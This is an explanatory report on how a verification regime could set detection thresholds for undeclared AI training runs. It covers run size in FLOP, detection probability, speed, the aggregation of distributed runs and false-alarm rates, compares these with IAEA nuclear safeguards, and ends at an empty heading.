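# Detection thresholds for undeclared AI training: size, probability, speed and the counting of distributed runs

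## What does a detection standard for undeclared training have to specify?

A detection standard for AI training states how well a monitoring system must be able to find training runs that a developer had a duty to report and did not. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Several proposed treaties would prohibit runs above some size. The verifier, which checks compliance with such rules, may be a regulator, another state or an international body. Undeclared runs are hard for the verifier to find because the inspected party (the developer, chip owner or state under scrutiny) never mentioned them. No monitoring system will detect every run, so the standard has to specify how big a run the system must catch, how reliably and how fast, and what counts as a single run. *US-China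 Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes verification mechanisms at different stages of maturity and calls for more research and testing.

### Measuring a run

A present-day AI model is a neural network, which in practice means a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The developer's chips run examples through the network, compute how far the output missed, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months. Almost all the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, so the number of arithmetic operations is a fair measure of how much training a model has had. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.

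The case for counting FLOP is mostly practical. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that the total roughly tracks a model's capability and cost, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that a cloud company can potentially check it without seeing the model. They concede that it now tracks capability less closely, since developers get part of their gains from extra computation at the time of use and from data generated by other models, but they still consider it the best proxy available before a model's release.

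The same study gives the formula that turns hardware into FLOP:

run size = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed actually used × time

Language model training usually uses between 20% and 60% of the chips' peak speed, a share called utilisation, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. The common yardstick for chips is Nvidia's H100, which does about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers; a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.5×10^19 FLOP, in a day. The reference run in this report uses 10,000 H100s at that utilisation to reach 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. Together they perform 3.5×10^23 FLOP a day, so the run takes about 29 days.

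The 29-day figure assumes 40% utilisation. The same run would take 58 days at 20% and 19 days at 60%. The formula also gives a plausible result for a real case. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s with about 4×10^25 FLOP, for which the formula gives 71 days at 40% utilisation. This is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for the largest models.

A developer can use fewer chips by running them for longer, since only the product of chips and time counts. The reference run takes about 290,000 H100-days in any arrangement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts (MW), and the power figures below use that ratio.

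| Number of H100s | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation | Approximate power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 | 1 MW |
| 10,000 | 29 | 10 MW |
| 100,000 | 2.9 | 100 MW |

The reference run is small by current standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the largest known run, which trained xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, fifty times as much as the reference run. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

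### What a large run leaves behind

Ten megawatts is roughly what ten thousand American homes use, and the electricity turns into heat that is hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a single cabinet of current AI chips, a little over two metres tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. Air alone cannot carry that heat away, so operators pump liquid past the chips and release the heat outdoors through large chillers or cooling towers, which show up in satellite pictures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how the group measures this cooling equipment in satellite and aerial images to infer a site's total power.

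People and supply chains leave traces too. In July 2025, around 3,000 workers from several organisations were on OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the packaging step.

These traces come from having many chips in one place, though, and reveal little about what the chips are doing. Cooling towers indicate that a site could host a run of a certain size, but not whether it does. Epoch AI lists 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, and single sites exceed 1,000 MW. The reference run would take up about 1% of the capacity of such a site, whose existence is already public.

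### Known chips and hidden chips

An undeclared run can therefore happen on declared chips or on undeclared ones, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole scheme for catching undeclared computation on this distinction. The verifier has to establish that nobody is making large undeclared use of declared chips and that nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips. The scheme accounts for chips rather than electricity or algorithms because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space.

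When chips are known, the verifier knows where they are and can bring in equipment. The difficulty is telling training from other work, since the same hardware also runs finished models for customers, which engineers call inference. Power meters, activity logs and taps on the cables between chips can all help, as can bookkeeping. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a data centre that keeps a register of its chips' work, lets the verifier test the register, and then argues that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few to have allowed a violation.

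A detection standard has to specify how accurate a site's accounts of chip use must be. A site with 100,000 H100s has 3 million chip-days available in a 30-day month, and the reference run needs about 290,000 of them, or just under 10%. At a site ten times as large, the same run needs about 1%. A percentage error too small to hide the run at the smaller site could therefore hide all of it at the larger one.

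A verifier must learn that hidden chips exist before it can monitor them. It can search for the data centres that house them, using satellite images, electricity records or informants, or it can track chips from the factory and investigate any that go missing. Scher and Thiergart put more trust in tracking the chips. They argue that secret data centres may be hard to spot and that several can now work together as one, whereas the chips all pass through a narrow supply chain.

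The size of a run affects the monitoring of known chips and the search for hidden facilities differently. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring known chips gets more expensive as the legal limit falls, because more actors become able to violate it, but that it does not fail at any particular size, because the verifier is already watching each chip. Searching for hidden facilities does fail below some size, because a small data centre looks like any other commercial building. A standard that names one detectable size for both settings will probably be too lax for known chips or unattainable for hidden ones.

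A developer might also declare a run but understate its size. Erben and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because the verifier has a report to test and can compare an estimate based on the hardware with one based on the model's design. These estimates can differ by up to a factor of two even when the developer is honest, so the comparison exposes only large understatements.

### Legal, registration and detection thresholds

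Discussions of compute limits tend to run three numbers together, partly because all of them are amounts of computing.

The legal threshold is the total computation, in FLOP, at which a training run becomes subject to a duty or a ban. The registration threshold is the size, in FLOP/s or number of chips, at which a group of chips must be reported, whatever its owner does with it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set both. It required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP and owners to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 100,000 H100s.

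Those two American figures fit together well. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the registration line needs 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so anyone able to break the reporting rule within a month would have been on the register. The same registration line does not fit the European legal threshold, because the 10,000 H100s of the reference run are only a tenth of the reportable size. A registration threshold has to follow from the legal threshold and an assumption about the longest run worth worrying about.

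The detection threshold is the smallest undeclared run that the monitoring system is designed to find. It describes the system and does not by itself create a duty for anyone. It need not equal the legal threshold. If it is higher, the verifier has no serious prospect of finding illegal runs that fall between the two, which may be tolerable if the gap is narrow. It could also be set lower. Baker and colleagues observe that a violation could be split between known and hidden chips, with each part too small to count as large on its own. They suggest a buffer, for instance searching each group of chips for runs half the size of the legal threshold. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, that means looking for runs of 5×10^24 FLOP, or 10,000 H100s running for about two weeks.

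### Size, probability, speed, aggregation and false alarms

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay in the magazine *War on the Rocks*, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size. He predicts a fight over what counts as adequate verification, and lists the questions it would turn on. "How large an undeclared run must the regime be able to detect?" comes first. He then asks with what probability the regime must detect it, how quickly, and how the parties should add up a run that is spread over several places. (He also asks when better training methods will make the agreed measure obsolete, but that concerns where the legal threshold should lie.)

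The size in the first question is the detection threshold. It is stated in FLOP, which satellites can't observe, so it has to be translated into a number of chips before anyone can use it. A satellite image can show a building with room for perhaps 10,000 chips, but the building looks the same whether the chips train a model for a month or sit idle. Saying that a system finds hidden runs of 10^25 FLOP therefore means that it finds groups of a certain number of chips, assuming their owner has a certain number of days to use them.

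Detection probability is the chance that the verifier finds a violation of a given size within a given time. A party that wants to avoid discovery will use either known or hidden chips, whichever are less well watched, so Baker and colleagues reason that the probability for the whole system is roughly that of its weakest part. If the verifier would catch 95% of violations on known chips and 30% of those on hidden chips, the overall probability is about 30%, and adding meters to known data centres will not raise it.

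Detection time is measured from the start of the violation. Daley remarks that a regime that discovers a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model has provided information but no warning. For the reference run, that leaves 29 days, minus the time the other side needs to respond. On 100,000 H100s, it leaves less than three days. Hardware has made this worse. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

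A detection standard also needs an aggregation rule, which specifies when to count separate sites as one. Four sites with 2,500 H100s each may all fall below every threshold a verifier has set, yet together they can carry out the reference run. Baker and colleagues count scattered chips as a single cluster if a single entity controls them. This covers one firm with many sites but leaves open how to treat several firms working together. Daley regards this as a different sort of problem from a hidden cluster. The verifier may see all the chips and still fail to attribute the work.

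The standard should also specify a fifth number, the rate of false alarms, which are signals of a violation where none took place. Daley's questions omit this rate, although he notes elsewhere in the essay that it is measurable. A detection probability is meaningless without it, because a monitor that always raised an alarm would catch every violation. In practice, the designer chooses the false-alarm rate, and the detection probability follows from it. For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the electric current feeding a chip and gives each stretch of work a score. Its designers set the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of declared work scores above it. A lower threshold catches more undeclared training but also flags more declared work.

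A low false-alarm rate per test can still produce many false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method that looks for the regular rhythm of training in a data centre's power draw. On simulated data, with an operator who hid nothing, it detected at least 96% of training at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But each test covers only five minutes, so at 288 tests a day, one honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, and the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list nearly 300. Kimpson and colleagues also evaluate each full day of observation as a unit, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. For the same 99 sites, that would mean about one false alarm every ten days, which an inspectorate could manage.

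Monitoring chip by chip is even more demanding. If each of the 10,000 chips in the reference run had its own sensor, and each sensor raised one false alarm a day, the verifier would face 10,000 false alarms a day. For the total to fall to one a day, each sensor could raise a false alarm only about once every 27 years.

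## How do nuclear safeguards set the same numbers?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used a detection standard of this kind since the 1970s. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept inspections of their nuclear material, known as safeguards. The model agreement for these inspections gives their aim as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use. The agreement did not quantify these terms, so a group of technical advisers spent several years on the problem and in 1977 proposed values for the quantity, detection time, detection probability and false-alarm rate. In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA conceded that physics alone could not determine these values and that the choice also had to involve policy.

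### From a bomb to kilograms and days

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing. Natural and low-enriched uranium need much more processing before they can be used in a weapon, so their significant quantity is higher, at 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

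The significant quantity is a detection threshold rather than a legal limit. A state with a comprehensive agreement has to declare practically all its peaceful nuclear material, so diverting even one kilogram of plutonium is a violation. The agency considers violations below its detection threshold too small for a bomb. AI rules lack this margin if they set the legal threshold where danger is thought to begin, because a run slightly too small to detect could already be dangerous.

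The agency sets its time limits according to how quickly a violator could work. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming it has already built the workshops, practised the process and finished all the other components. The agency uses conversion time to set its timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors visit.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
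|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

"Detection time" has a slightly different meaning in the 2022 glossary than in the AI debate. It is the time available to discover a step towards a weapon, for instance the time from the diversion of material until it is ready, whether or not anyone discovers the step.

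The agency sets an inspection goal for each facility, with a quantity component for size and a timeliness component for speed. To meet the quantity component, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over a whole accounting period and that the facility did not secretly produce weapon-usable material. To meet the timeliness component, they must check periodically during the year that nobody has removed a significant quantity all at once.

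### What the 90% refers to

Inspectors can't measure everything in a store, so they draw a random sample. The IAEA (2014) lists three levels of detection probability, 20%, 50% and 90%, and chooses between them according to the material and the purpose of the inspection. Material that could go straight into a weapon gets the higher levels. The size of the sample follows from a formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

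N is the number of containers in the store, β is the accepted probability of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of containers that together hold a significant quantity. In a store of 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, D is 4. Inspectors must then check 11 containers for a detection probability of 20%, 32 for 50% and 88 for 90%, so going from 50% to 90% nearly triples the number of containers they check.

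The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a falsified container whenever they measure one. They may miss a container that has lost only a little of its contents, which makes the real detection probability lower than the planned one.

These percentages apply to samples of declared items at declared sites, not to the chance of uncovering a secret weapons programme. In its booklet, the IAEA aimed for 90–95% in material accounting but admitted that it had no method for calculating the overall probability of detection at a plant that also relied on cameras and seals. If a verifier of AI training adopted the 90% figure, it would cover only known chips, and the verifier would still need a figure for hidden ones.

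The agency generally sets a low false-alarm rate for its statistical tests, such as 1%. Few false alarms turn into accusations, because inspectors follow up anomalies and usually find an innocent cause, such as a printing error or a faulty instrument.

### Many small removals

Taking a significant quantity in a single action is called abrupt diversion. In protracted diversion, a state removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. This is the nuclear form of the aggregation problem, since no single removal looks important. The agency's solution is to add up whatever is missing from one accounting area over the whole period, which normally lasts no more than a year. The operator takes stock at the end, and the inspectors check this sum:

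material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If no material had been diverted and the instruments were perfect, the result would be zero. Real measurements of powders, liquids and scrap had an uncertainty of about 1% when the agency wrote its booklet. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) gives the example of a small reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plant handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year containing about 800 kg of plutonium, so a 1% error is 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

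Suppose those 8 kg are one standard deviation and inspectors raise an alarm when more than 16 kg seem to be missing. The alarm would then go off in about 2% of years when nothing is missing, but it would detect a real loss of 8 kg only 16% of the time. To detect that loss with 95% probability at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the standard deviation would have to be about 2.4 kg. Some commercial plants are ten times as large, so the same percentage error there is ten times as many kilograms. Accounts of chip use at large data centres have the same weakness.

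At a few plants handling low-enriched uranium, the agency raised its inspection goal to as much as five significant quantities. It argued that a state would still have to enrich the uranium or put it through a reactor, which would give inspectors further chances to notice. A finished AI model needs no comparable processing, so inspectors would not get those further chances.

A calculation done separately for each plant does not cover a state that takes less than a significant quantity from each of many plants. The IAEA called this "partitioning" and decided not to try to counter it, because it thought the scheme would require too many operators and staff to act together and that stopping it would take inspections no government would accept. The first reason is doubtful for AI, because one company can own many data centres and run them from one office, so a distributed run would probably need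 far fewer people to keep the secret.

Inspectors visit two sites at the same time so that the same material can't be moved between them and counted twice. A count of chips would need the same precaution.

### From uniform criteria to state-by-state plans

Between 1988 and 1995 the agency developed its Safeguards Criteria, which prescribed how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of facility. The criteria were the same for every state, because the agency assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. But they mostly covered declared facilities, and after the 1991 Gulf War the world learned how far Iraq had got with a secret nuclear programme. The agency then began to look at each state as a whole.

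Analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now list the technically plausible paths by which a particular state could acquire one significant quantity. A path might involve diverting used fuel, extracting the plutonium at a declared facility and turning it into metal at a secret one. The analysts set an objective of detecting each step, rank these objectives, and decide how well inspectors must meet them. A target can combine size, probability and time by requiring a certain probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The analysis covers what a state is technically able to do and leaves out guesses about its intentions.

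The IAEA (2014) explained that under the old criteria, inspections had become more focused on completing the listed activities than on achieving their purpose. By the end of 2019, the IAEA (2020) had drawn up plans for 131 states with comprehensive agreements. Those 131 states held 97% of the safeguarded material in all states with such agreements.

A verifier of AI training could use the same method, since a country with few chips and no chip industry has fewer ways to carry out a large undeclared run. The drawback is that similar facilities no longer get similar treatment. In the early 1980s, the agency applied the same inspection effort to all facilities of one type to avoid discriminating between states.

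### Are the quantities too large and the deadlines too slow?

The best-known criticism of these numbers comes from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group that commissioned a series of studies in 2005 and 2006. Its director concluded in *Falling Behind* (Sokolski 2008) that the agency's criteria were over 30 years old and needed updating. Cochran made the technical case in a paper for the same project.

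Cochran would cut the significant quantities for weapon-usable material to about an eighth, or roughly 1 kg for plutonium. Much of the dispute is about how much technical skill to assume. The agency acknowledged in its booklet that states with advanced weapons programmes can build a weapon with less material, but set them aside as special cases. Cochran's estimates vary widely with technical ability and the size of the explosion. The eightfold cut fits a highly capable state building a small weapon, while his figures for a less capable state building a larger one are much closer to the agency's.

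Cochran accepts the conversion time of 7–10 days for metal. He estimates that in 1945 Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. But he is puzzled that the agency then allows itself a month for detection. A possible explanation, based on the booklet, is that the advisers had asked for detection times of the same order of magnitude as the conversion times, and the agency took this to mean one to three times as long, which allows up to a month for a ten-day conversion.

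His more serious objection is that even ten days would be too short. Agency staff could not prepare a report for their governing board in that time, let alone get the matter to the UN Security Council and leave time for diplomacy. Cochran concludes that inspections cannot give timely warning for this material, and that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold a significant quantity of it. Sokolski also wants the agency to distinguish between what it can safeguard and what it can only monitor, where it may discover a diversion after the fact.

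Safeguards can also fall short of their goals in practice. *IAEA Inspections and Safeguards* (Sokolski, 2025) cites a 2005 internal audit that found 12 camera blackouts of more than 30 hours over six years. Inspectors learned of the blackouts only when they visited the sites every 90 days to collect the recordings. Sokolski also recommends accepting a false-alarm rate above 5%, which would let inspectors catch more real diversions but require more follow-up work.

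The IAEA had explained its choices two decades before Cochran wrote. A full inventory requires the operator to stop the plant and clean out the equipment, which often takes longer than ten days, so an inventory every ten days would end production. Most operators were reluctant to do more than one or two a year. Between inventories, the agency used seals, cameras and partial counts. It also thought abrupt diversion unlikely, because a state in a hurry could legally leave the treaty with three months' notice.

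This explains well why inspectors cannot work faster at a running plant, but it does not answer the criticism that a month is too late. The agency's better defence is deterrence, because a state that expects to be caught may never start, even if it would be caught only after building a bomb. How well deterrence works depends on the penalties, which the agency said it could not predict.

### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

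Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools, judges how feasible each would be, and discusses three in detail. Krawec rates a database of public information as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. The IAEA refreshes its own such database twice a day with news, papers and social media posts. Krawec gives voluntary reporting by developers a medium rating, and an itemised inventory of the hardware in each data centre a low one because no international body has the power to demand it.

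This order is awkward for a detection standard because the sampling formula and the material balance both depend on an inventory, and a database of news reports doesn't provide a detection probability. Krawec's obstacle is institutional and a treaty could remove it, but some other differences would remain.

Computation leaves no material to measure later. Plutonium that inspectors fail to measure this year is normally still there the next, and an enrichment plant leaves particles on its surfaces that they can collect and analyse. Inspectors can count a chip after it has spent a month training a model, but the count does not show what the chip did, so the verifier has to record its use at the time or rely on logs. Enrichment work is a closer nuclear comparison for the FLOP because it is also an activity rather than a substance, and the agency was less able to verify it. Cochran quotes an assessment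 that the agency's procedures could not detect a plant producing more low-enriched uranium than it declared.

Trained models can also be copied. A state that hands back eight kilograms of plutonium no longer has it, but a developer who surrenders a model may keep another copy, and a single successful violation can supply any number of users. There is no conversion time after the violation, because the model is ready when the run ends. Both facts make late detection less valuable than in the nuclear case.

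The dangerous amount of computation falls as training methods improve. The agency's figure of 8 kg for plutonium has stayed the same since the 1970s, and critics call it outdated even though the physics of plutonium has not changed. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, for example, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3×10^23 in five years, and the 10,000 H100s that now need 29 days to train it would finish in about one. The agency adopted its values as provisional, to be used until it developed new ones, but an AI standard would need a fixed date for revision.

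## How large an undeclared run must be detectable?

Nuclear inspectors can start from the amount of plutonium in a bomb, but the designer of an AI standard has to start from a capability that nobody should build, or build in secret, and estimate how many FLOP of training it needs. Reducing that estimate by a safety margin gives the legal threshold. The detection threshold then depends on how long the verifier needs to respond and how much of the margin it is willing to use up.

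### From a capability to a legal threshold

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help to develop another model that could, or be modified to do either. This broad definition lowers the threshold, because a model that speeds up AI research may be weaker than one that can do catastrophic harm directly.

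It is harder to say how much computation such a model takes because, as Barnett concedes, nobody knows what a model will be able to do before training it. Legislators have therefore used existing models as reference points. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2.1×10^25 FLOP. The European threshold of 10^25 covers GPT-4 and its contemporaries, while the American threshold of 10^26 was about five times the GPT-4 figure and higher than any model then known. Neither threshold was based on a measurement of how much training a model needs before it can cause a particular harm.

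The margin is needed for two reasons. Developers can improve a finished model with further training and better tools, and Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that these enhancements can be worth as much as 5 to 30 times more training. They suggest a buffer, with oversight starting at a lower threshold. Training methods also improve, so the capability will take less computation by the time anyone revises the rule. Put together:

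legal threshold = computation the capability takes today ÷ (gain from later enhancement × improvement in methods before the next revision)

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, later enhancement is equivalent to ten times more training compute, and methods improve tenfold before the threshold is revised in a year. The legal threshold would then be 10^25 FLOP, or about 3×10^24 if the enhancement factor were 30. The two factors may overlap, since some estimates of how fast methods improve already include enhancement. The starting figure of 10^27 is the weakest part of the calculation, and a tenfold error in it shifts the threshold tenfold.

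### Why the detection threshold can differ from the legal one

If a run at constant speed reaches the legal threshold after T days and the other side needs R days to respond, a verifier that wants to stop the run must find it at this size:

detection threshold = legal threshold × (1 − R/T)

For the 29-day reference run and a response time of 10 days, that is about 6.6×10^24 FLOP. If the run is shorter than the response time, as it would be on 100,000 H100s, the verifier has to detect the chips before the run begins.

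The detection threshold can also be higher than the legal one if small excesses do little harm. In the example above, a run needs 10^26 FLOP today to produce the capability after a tenfold enhancement, but the law applies from 10^25. A system that only finds runs above 5×10^25 would still catch every dangerous one. The IAEA has a similar margin between one kilogram of plutonium and eight. But in the example, the designer had set part of the margin aside to allow for improving methods. If methods improve tenfold a year, the dangerous size falls from 10^26 to 5×10^25 in less than four months, and after that the system misses dangerous runs.

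The detection threshold for hidden chips will sometimes be higher than the legal one, even if the designers would prefer otherwise. For example, 1,000 H100s can reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and a search can easily miss so few hidden chips.

### Figures in force and proposed

The legal and proposed thresholds span a factor of 1,000, even excluding reporting duties. Koopmanschap and Barten compiled figures from four 2025 proposals: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people.

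| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence | Risk it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | Systemic risk from models that match the most advanced |
| California's SB 53, in force | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |
| US order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | Reporting | Security risks from future models |
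| Same order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | Reporting | Misuse for biological weapons |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for further training of a finished model | Ban | Superintelligence |
| Same proposal | 10^22 | Monitoring | Early steps towards it |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Ban | Catastrophic risk from frontier training |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban | Superintelligence |
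| Same two proposals | 10^25 | Licence | Models approaching the cap |

The European Union presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model is safe. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

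The proposals for a ban differ mainly in how close to superintelligence they would let developers come. The largest known run used about 5×10^26 FLOP. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow a run twice that size, while a cap of 10^24 would forbid any run larger than one five-hundredth of that size. To enforce the higher cap, a verifier would look for a million H100s running for 29 days and drawing about 1,000 MW. To enforce the lower one, it would look for 1,000 H100s running for the same time and drawing about 1 MW.

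A threshold can also clash with other limits in the same proposal. Miotti and colleagues would cap computing speed at 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s. If that cap applies to the peak speed of a whole site, the site would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the speed limit would constrain runs there long before the size cap did.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online companion to a 2025 book arguing for a worldwide halt, uses the same FLOP figures as Scher and colleagues. It requires registration of any group of chips faster than 16 H100s. An unregistered group at that limit would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the registration threshold fits the main ban well. But the same group could reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training in about six months. The draft describes its numbers as best guesses that need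 more study, and would let the head of the new agency change thresholds immediately in an emergency, subject to approval within thirty days.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

If better network designs, training procedures and data cut the computation a capability needs by a factor r every year, then after t years:

computation needed = computation needed today ÷ r^t

The usual value of r, the factor by which the computation needed for a fixed performance falls each year, has been about 3. It comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that this computation halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At r = 3, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.1×10^24 FLOP in two years.

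That figure covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated that, counting all training, the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. This is the newest overall estimate. At that rate, the same capability would take 10^23 FLOP after two years.

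| Annual fall | Computation after one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) | H100s for a 29-day run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5×10^24 | 2.5×10^24 | 2,500 |
| 3× | 3.3×10^24 | 1.1×10^24 | 1,100 |
| 10× | 10^24 | 10^23 | 100 |
| 50× | 2×10^23 | 4×10^21 | 4 |

Today the run would need 10,000 H100s. A detection system that is adequate at the start could therefore be of little use two years later. The choice between threefold and tenfold changes the number of chips the system must find by a factor of eleven.

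Estimates vary this much partly because there is little public data. One method picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with successively less computation, and fits a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, used this method but had to choose subjective weights for the different capability levels. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about tenfold, with a range from 2 to 400, and called the method quite unreliable. The method can produce absurd results when two models are released close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the computation, which would compound to a factor of more than 200 million over a year.

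The lower figures are also still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses about 3 for models with downloadable weights. Epoch AI itself calls the evidence shoddy.

Averages also don't show whether small runs benefit as much as large ones, which matters a great deal to a verifier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as runs grow: the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. In the paper's experiments, the modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If this pattern holds, dangerous capabilities will reach small clusters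 more slowly than the headline rates suggest. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below the sizes at issue here, and did not cover better data or later stages of training.

For planning, tenfold seems the best central value, but the upper end of the range should determine how often to revise the standard. The time until a system starts to miss a dangerous run is:

years left = log(computation needed today ÷ detection threshold) ÷ log(r)

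If a capability takes 10^27 FLOP to train today and the system detects runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, the capability will stay detectable for 4.2 years if the compute required falls threefold a year, two years if it falls tenfold and 1.2 years if it falls fiftyfold. In all three cases, a standard with a five-year term would fail before the term ended.

### What a pretraining total misses

Pretraining used to account for nearly all of a model's training, so its FLOP were a reasonable measure of the total. Developers now put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model after pretraining. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained as much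 on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times more training.

Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers could keep improving old base models with little extra computation, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this. GPT-5 is a partial counterexample. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model. A verifier that looked only for larger pretraining runs would have expected a weaker model. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to cover this route, but to enforce it the verifier must find runs a tenth the size of those under the main ban.

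Distillation is the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training computation. Developers usually count only the small model's training, which greatly understates the computation needed to produce the capability. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could be distilled equally well, the copy would take 3×10^23 FLOP, though a result from a small language model of the 2010s may not carry over. Distillation helps others catch up with an existing model, but it does not by itself produce a model more capable than the best existing one. It is therefore a larger problem for a rule meant to stop existing capabilities from spreading than for one meant to prevent new ones.

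The third omission is computation spent when a model answers. Running a model for longer on a hard problem can improve its performance without further training. Erben and colleagues leave this computation out of a threshold for developers because it happens after the model reaches its users. Barnett thinks a verifier might have to monitor inference as well, but adds that dangerous amounts of it may need large clusters that are already monitored. Monitoring those clusters covers only models that need a great deal of extra computation. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, which is why Barnett wants a halt to prevent the training itself.

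### Should the threshold be low or high?

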